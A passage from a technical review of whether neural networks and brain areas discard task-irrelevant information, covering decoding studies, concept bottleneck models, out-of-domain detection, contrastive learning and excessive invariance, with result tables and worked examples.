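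Training on the task alone wasn't enough to produce this loss. The networks that lost colour information obeyed Dale's law, meaning that each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to. They had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units per area, with sparse connections between areas. Colour decoding fell to chance when at most 2 to 5 percent of the possible connections from excitatory units to inhibitory units in the next area were present. Networks with one or two areas retained colour information in the last area, as did networks without Dale's law, even when the latter had only 1 percent of the connections between areas.

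By contrast, changing the learning rate, the penalties on weights and activity, or the number of units made little difference in the main design, unlike in the CIFAR-10 result, where the learning rate determined the outcome. In the recurrent networks, sparse connections between areas seem to matter more than the details of training.

Another reviewer argued that the loss of colour information was built into the model. On this view, the first area receives the stimulus directly, so later areas will contain less of it, and the comparison with prefrontal and premotor cortex may mean little. The networks without Dale's law are partial evidence against this, because they had the same sequence of areas but kept the colour information. However, they don't show that the real connection between the two brain areas works like the one in the model.

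The prefrontal recordings do meet one condition for the mechanism. The activity patterns that encode direction and colour have an overlap of 0.18, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means identical. Connections could therefore pass on the direction without much of the colour. The researchers propose recording from both areas at once to test whether this happens.

The near-zero values also depend partly on the networks' internal noise. To stop the decoders from overfitting, the researchers raised its standard deviation from 0.05 during training to 0.1 when they collected activity for decoding. A faint colour signal might be readable at the lower noise level but not at the higher one.

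### Attributes that stay in large models

Recent measurements mostly suggest that large vision models retain irrelevant information. *IRIS* (2026) describes a test of whether vision transformers retain the orientation of striped patterns. A linear decoder predicted sin 2θ and cos 2θ from each layer's average activity, where θ is the orientation. Doubling the angle gives the same target to patterns half a turn apart, which look the same. The decodability score was above 95 percent in every model and layer tested, even in layers where orientation no longer organised the overall pattern of activity.

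This is clear evidence that the transformers retain orientation, but the stripes made the test easy. Almost nothing else varied between the images, so even a small effect of orientation on the activity would have been detectable. These transformers are also general-purpose, and their users may need orientation for a later task. If so, the code can keep orientation and still be minimal.

A vision-language model provides a better test because the user's question defines the task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict attributes of a scene from a model's internal activity. For both computer-generated scenes and ordinary photographs, the probes predicted nearly all attributes with almost perfect accuracy, including the colour and number of background objects that the question didn't mention.

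The tuned lens is a trained tool that converts each layer's activity into scores for possible next words. Even the two highest scores at each layer, tracked through the network, retained much of the information about attributes that nobody had asked about. However, the main result uses the best layer for each attribute, so it shows that the information is present somewhere in the model but not that it lasts to the final layer.

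Information that seems to disappear in one part of a model can also become decodable again later. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes could predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, even from black-and-white photographs. Further training as part of a vision-language model sometimes made this colour harder to decode from the vision component, but it became decodable again after the visual interface or inside the language component.

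The later stages receive the image only through the vision component. Unless the accompanying text names the object, the data processing inequality implies that any information they contain about its typical colour was already in the vision component's output. The language component may recognise the banana from that output and supply "yellow" from what it learned in training. A researcher who had tested only the vision component with a linear probe might have concluded that further training had removed the information, but the training had probably only changed its form.

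### Why the results differ

| Study | What the system outputs | What the researchers tried to decode | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalburge and Lengyel, cue combination | a continuous estimate | all spike counts | the only hidden layer | nearly as much as in a copy |
| Kleinman and colleagues, checkerboard | one of 2 to 20 directions | colour | last layer | little or none |
| Kleinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | even or odd | image class | last hidden layer | no surplus, with some settings |
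| Kleinman and colleagues, monkeys | left or right | colour, target configuration | premotor cortex | little |
| *What do your logits know?* | an answer in words | attributes not asked about | best layer for each attribute | nearly everything |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. The checkerboard networks still carried colour information in their early layers, so a test there would have given the opposite result. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks for cue combination had only one hidden layer, followed by a linear output. A linear output can't perform division, so the hidden layer had to prepare for it and therefore acted as both an early and a late layer.

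The form of the output probably matters too. A classifier does well if it maps all inputs with the same label close together, which removes other differences between them as a side effect. A network that outputs a continuous quantity has to keep its activity graded and gains less from such clustering. This may explain why training put less pressure on Kalburge and Lengyel's networks to compress, but not why they kept so much information when two numbers would have been enough for cue combination.

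Whether testing one variable is enough depends on the input. With two colours, the checkerboard input contains only 2 bits, apart from a little added noise, and the direction accounts for one of them. A layer that determines the direction and has no information about colour can't have information about the target configuration either, because direction and configuration together would reveal the colour. Decoding colour is therefore almost a complete test of minimality in this task. In CIFAR-10, testing one variable is far too little, because a layer could lose the image class and still keep the background, the lighting and the position of the object.

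A successful decoder is also stronger evidence than a failed one, because a decoder can miss information that is present. The results from large models and from Kalburge and Lengyel's networks are therefore more secure than the reports of information loss in trained networks and premotor cortex.

Noise makes it more likely that a decoder will fail to recover a nuisance, because it can erase a weak trace entirely. Neurons fire variably, every unit in the three-area network fluctuates randomly, and Achille and Soatto added noise to the weights. Large vision models usually run without such noise, so a trace that would be lost in a brain stays decodable. Researchers could compare the systems more fairly by gradually adding noise to each one and recording when the nuisance can no longer be decoded, and whether the answer still can be at that point.

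Changing the task in the cue-combination experiment would separate some of these explanations. The networks could report whether the stimulus lies in the left or right half of its range instead of estimating its value, with the same spike counts, hidden layer and probes. If the input probe then did much worse on these networks than on a copying network, the continuous output would be a likely reason why the original networks kept so much information about their input. If it did just as well, the cause would more likely be the single hidden layer or the decision to test for the whole input.

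## Whether discarding information helps or harms

Ordinary training often leaves irrelevant information in a network, and the network can still give accurate answers. Removing that information is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit, such as better performance in unfamiliar conditions or a network that people can understand. Some studies report such benefits, while others report harm.

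Comparing reports of benefit and harm requires separating whether a code is minimal for its training task from whether that task covers what the user wants. A network trained only to tell apples from pears can have a minimal code and still be useless to a grocer who wants to know which fruit is ripe. Much of the reported harm comes from training tasks that leave out something the user wants.

### Robustness to new rotations

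A nuisance can't mislead a classifier if the classifier's input doesn't contain it. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) tests this argument on handwritten digits that are upright or rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees in either direction. The network has a predictive code, which feeds the classifier, and a second code for everything else. Training favours reconstructing the image from both codes together, but penalises information in the predictive code and any dependence between the two codes.

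To calculate that information, they add noise built from the codes of other inputs:

z = f(x) + S(x)ε.

In the ideal case, the noise ε has the same distribution as z, so I(Z;X) = −E[log₂|det S(x)|]. For example, if S halves the noise in every unit, the code carries 1 bit per unit. The exact formula requires an infinite sum, which is cut off at the number of examples in a training batch.

| Method | Digit accuracy at training angles (percent) | At ±55 degrees | At ±65 degrees | Rotation decoded from the predictive code (chance is 20 percent) |
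|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, which uses rotation labels in training | 95.8 | 82.6 | 66.2 | 38.4 |
| UAI, an earlier method without rotation labels | 97.7 | 85.6 | 69.6 | 33.8 |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, best version | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.2 | 20.0 |

The method whose code made rotation hardest to decode was also the most accurate at new angles, but its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points between the training angles and 65 degrees. A code that is invariant across five angles can still change at a sixth. Three versions of the method reduced rotation decoding to chance, yet their accuracy at 65 degrees ranged from 70.7 to 73.2 percent, so something besides the loss of rotation information affects robustness. The comparison did not include an ordinary network, so the total benefit is hard to judge.

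The second code keeps the rotation, so the network as a whole doesn't discard it. The experiment supports giving the classifier a restricted code, but it doesn't show that the rest of the system has to discard nuisance information.

### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models are networks whose internal units are each trained to predict a named concept, such as whether a bird has a yellow wing. The network computes its answer from these units, so a person can inspect them and correct mistakes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that training only requires each unit to be sufficient for its concept. A unit could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

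The minimal version adds a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that unit Z_j has about the input beyond its concept C_j. If the unit is sufficient and C_j is its task variable, this is the excess information. In practice, the penalty pulls a unit's average output toward 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to that average. If the average is 3 for most images with the concept but 4 when the floor is red, the penalty for each red-floor image is (4 − 3)²/2 = 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits.

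To measure what the units reveal about a factor N outside the concept list, Almudévar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty reduction ratio,

I(N;Z|C)/H(N).

They estimate it by training one classifier to predict N from the concepts and another from the concepts and the code. If N has 2 bits of entropy, a ratio of 25 percent means the code supplies half a bit about N that the concepts don't. They call every factor outside the list a nuisance, even one that helps with the task. The table covers these task-related factors, which are not nuisances for the task in the sense of Achille and Soatto's theorem.

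| Data set and task | Ratio with no, weak and strong penalty (percent) | Task accuracy with no, weak and strong penalty (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, object shape | 28.1, 10.7, 0.0 | 99.9, 92.7, 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 18.1, 2.5, 0.0 | 100.0, 100.0, 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, image class | 18.5, 18.0, 17.6 | 73.8, 72.4, 70.5 |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8, 3.4, 2.4 | 77.6, 78.3, 73.5 |
| AwA2, animal class | 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 | 91.1, 90.6, 88.7 |

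Almudévar and colleagues interpret the fall in task accuracy as a sign that the answers depend less on information outside the concept list, not as a defect. They point out that the units still predict their concepts about as well as before (95.8 percent on CUB with the strong penalty, against 96.3 without it). Their interpretation is reasonable if the user wants answers that the listed concepts fully explain, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know an object's shape. Shapes3D has four shapes, so 30 percent accuracy is close to guessing. The strong penalty removed most of the information the task required because shape wasn't on the concept list.

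The case for minimality is clearer for factors that are irrelevant to the task, such as orientation in Shapes3D. The ordinary concept model had a ratio of 20.6 percent for orientation, and even the weak penalty reduced this to zero while task accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

The CIFAR-10 result fits their explanation less well. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points, but the ratio hardly changed. The penalty may have removed useful information that the measured attributes don't cover. The ratio may have stayed high because the units predict their concepts with only about 85 percent accuracy. When the network is uncertain whether an animal has fur, the "fur" unit takes an intermediate value, which carries information about the image beyond the true concept label.

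Correcting concepts by hand also worked better with the penalty. The usual method sets a unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its normal values, which overwrites anything else the unit encodes. In ordinary concept models, correcting many concepts could increase the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most, especially when the researchers corrected only some concepts. The methods performed almost equally on AwA2, where every model had little unlisted information, which is consistent with this explanation. Part of the improvement may come from having fixed targets, since the experimenter then knows what value to give each unit.

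### Fewer variables and smaller networks

A network may also be easier to interpret if it uses fewer inputs. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) multiplies the input X by a matrix B before passing it to an ordinary network g, so the prediction is g(BX). Each row of B forms one weighted sum of the inputs, and each column contains the weights for one input variable. Penalties push whole rows and columns to zero, which removes unneeded sums and variables, and a further penalty shrinks the network.

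They prove that, as the data set grows, the probability that the method finds the smallest adequate number of sums, the relevant variables and the smallest adequate network approaches 1. The proof assumes that the target function is smooth and that every relevant row, column and weight is large enough to detect. The penalties also have to lie in a range that depends on the unknown size of the smallest adequate network. In practice, they choose the penalties based on performance on validation data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have found the right structure in a particular data set.

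In one simulation with 200 variables and five relevant sums, the method selected 4.4 sums on average and had a prediction error of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary network. When predicting how many comments a blog post would get, it used about 31 of the 280 variables and reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.36. The gain was much less certain in a study of gene activity and cognitive decline, because the errors were 0.42 and 0.43 and the variation between runs was larger than that difference.

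"Minimal" here means having the fewest sums, which is different from having the smallest I(Z;X). Suppose the task is to say whether two fair bits differ. One row is enough, since it can add the bits to give 0, 1 or 2, and g can answer "yes" for 1. But the sum carries 1.5 bits of information about the input, while the answer requires only 1. The method can show that a prediction doesn't use certain variables, which is useful to a doctor or geneticist, but it doesn't test whether the code has discarded all irrelevant information about the remaining variables.

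### Images from another domain

A classifier of colon tissue should notice if someone gives it a chest X-ray by mistake. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that training on tissue images alone removes the information the classifier would need to do this. They divide the input into class features and domain features, which are independent of the class features and show what kind of image it is. Every training image comes from the same domain, so the domain features don't help predict the label. Their theorem states that a sufficient code that minimises I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y) has no information about the domain features. This is essentially the earlier bound on nuisance information.

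The resulting failure doesn't follow from full compression alone, although Yang and colleagues call it inevitable. Mutual information depends on the training distribution, which contains no X-rays. A code could give the tissue class for tissue images and a special value for everything else. The special value would never occur on the training data, so this code would be exactly as minimal as one without it, yet it would detect every X-ray. The failure occurs only if the network also processes foreign images just as it processes tissue, which is plausible because nothing in training rewards using the special value.

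They tested the idea on 11 data sets, each from a single domain, such as satellite images, butterflies or playing cards. In each, they left a third of the classes out of training, so a detector had to flag both new classes from the same domain and images from other domains. The table gives results for colon tissue. The score is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 95.

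| Detector | New tissue classes (percent) | Other domains (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| ReAct, which caps unusually high activations | 39.0 | 61.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the training classes | 40.8 | 12.5 |
| Nearest neighbours in a frozen general-purpose network | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Domain filter followed by ReAct | 40.6 | 0.7 |

(The abstract gives 53 percent as the result for handwritten digits, but this is the average over eight foreign data sets. The rate for digits alone was 38.2 percent.)

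The first three detectors use the same trained network. The Mahalanobis distance identifies most foreign images from that network's internal features, so the features still contain a good deal of information about the domain. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the first two detectors use the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the domain information directly and that a detector may perform poorly even when plenty of it is present.

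Their remedy, domain filtering, uses a second, frozen network, DINOv2, which was trained on a wide variety of images. If a new image is too far from the training images in DINOv2's representation, the filter rejects it. Otherwise, an ordinary detector checks whether it belongs to a known class. Averaged over ten of the data sets, adding the filter to a nearest-neighbour detector reduced the error on other domains from 25.8 to 2.5 percent and barely affected the error on new classes. It helped much less with photographs of rocks, where the error fell from 61.8 to 52.5 percent, because outliers such as a marble countertop had made the filter too permissive.

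The hospital wants to know both the tissue type and whether the image shows tissue. A code that is minimal for tissue type may not contain the information needed to answer the second question. Adding that question to the training task wouldn't help, because every training image shows tissue. The filter works because DINOv2's training included other kinds of images.

### Later tasks in contrastive learning

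In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled images. It receives two altered versions of each image, called views, which might differ in cropping and colour, and learns to give them similar representations. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) explained that if the views share too little, the representation lacks information that a later task needs, and if they share too much, it also keeps irrelevant detail. The best choice of views depends on the later task, which is often unknown during training.

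Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculated the loss. Each view acts as the label for the other, so a minimal sufficient code Z of the first view V₁ keeps only what it shares with the second view V₂. For a later task T,

I(V₁;T) = I(Z;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂).

The last term is the information about T that the code loses because it is in the first view but not the second. Suppose V₁ = (A, B) and V₂ = (A, C), where A, B and C are independent fair bits. The minimal code is A, which allows perfect accuracy if the later task is to report A but only chance accuracy if the task is to report B.

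To test this, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards reconstructing the input from the code. The table compares SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with and without this term. In each case, a linear classifier predicted the label from the frozen network's representation.

| Images used in training | Later task | SimCLR accuracy (percent) | With reconstruction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
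| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 classes | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | flower species | 42.8 | 54.2 |
| STL-10 | STL-10 classes | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| STL-10 | traffic signs | 80.3 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet classes | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet | flower species | 93.5 | 94.5 |

The extra term made a large difference when the later task used unfamiliar images and almost none on the original data set. It also helped much less after training on ImageNet, probably because a network trained on such varied images already has most of the features it needs. The term may help identify flower species because training randomly changed the colours of the views, which discourages the code from keeping colour.

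Longer training made the problem worse. As training on CIFAR-10 went from 100 to 600 epochs, accuracy rose on CIFAR-10 but fell on the other data sets. Increasing the weight of the reconstruction term raised accuracy up to a point, then lowered it. The problem also occurs outside contrastive learning. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 labels, adding a different term that also rewards keeping input information raised accuracy on flowers from 46.1 to 53.2 percent and left CIFAR-10 accuracy almost unchanged.

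These results are good evidence that narrow training can hurt later tasks, but weaker evidence that the original codes were minimal. Wang and colleagues didn't measure I(Z;V₁). They tried two penalties meant to remove unshared information, saw little change in accuracy and concluded that there was little left to remove. Penalties that were too weak would have given the same result. The reconstruction term may also have made existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

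These results don't contradict the definition of minimality, because naming a flower is a different task from predicting the second view. The experiments give quantitative support to the argument that a system with unknown future tasks should delete little. One compromise is to store the extra information separately, as Jaiswal and colleagues do with their second code. Almudévar and colleagues similarly suggest that future concept models include an additional variable for useful information that no named concept covers.

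### Changes that alter the correct answer

A network can also be insensitive to changes that matter for its task. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers were too invariant to many task-relevant changes as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. They partly blamed the usual cross-entropy loss and proposed an objective that encourages a network to use all task-dependent features.

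Minimality neither causes nor prevents this problem. If shape and sunshine both predict the label perfectly in the training photographs, a code that keeps only sunshine is as minimal as one that keeps both, because the second feature adds no information in those photographs. But if someone later changes the shape alone, only the code that keeps both features responds.

Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is positive, and training requires the same output after any change of up to 1.5. The output for an input of 1 must then match the output for −0.5, even though the correct answers differ. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that altered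 the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) used human judgements of the altered images to show that such classifiers make many more errors under attack than their official robustness scores suggest. It also argued that data augmentation, which adds altered examples to the training set, may reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance.

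*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests both kinds of change on problems where a program can calculate the right answer. The networks label the edges of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The researchers attached a second graph of 16 points to an original graph of the same size. Some attachments left the original graph's correct labels unchanged, while others altered them.

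With ordinary training, one type of network wrongly changed a label in 2.91 percent of the cases where an attachment left the correct answer unchanged. Several kinds of invariance training reduced this to between 0.52 and 2.02 percent, with almost perfect performance on the unedited graphs. But they also made the network less likely to respond when an attachment did change the answer. Sensitivity would have appeared intact in a check that only edited the original graph. In a second type of network, which passes messages between neighbouring points, invariance training also suppressed the response to answer-changing attachments but prevented far fewer wrong changes.

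Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with larger graphs rather than from invariance. Every edited graph had 32 points, a size that appeared in invariance training but not in ordinary training.
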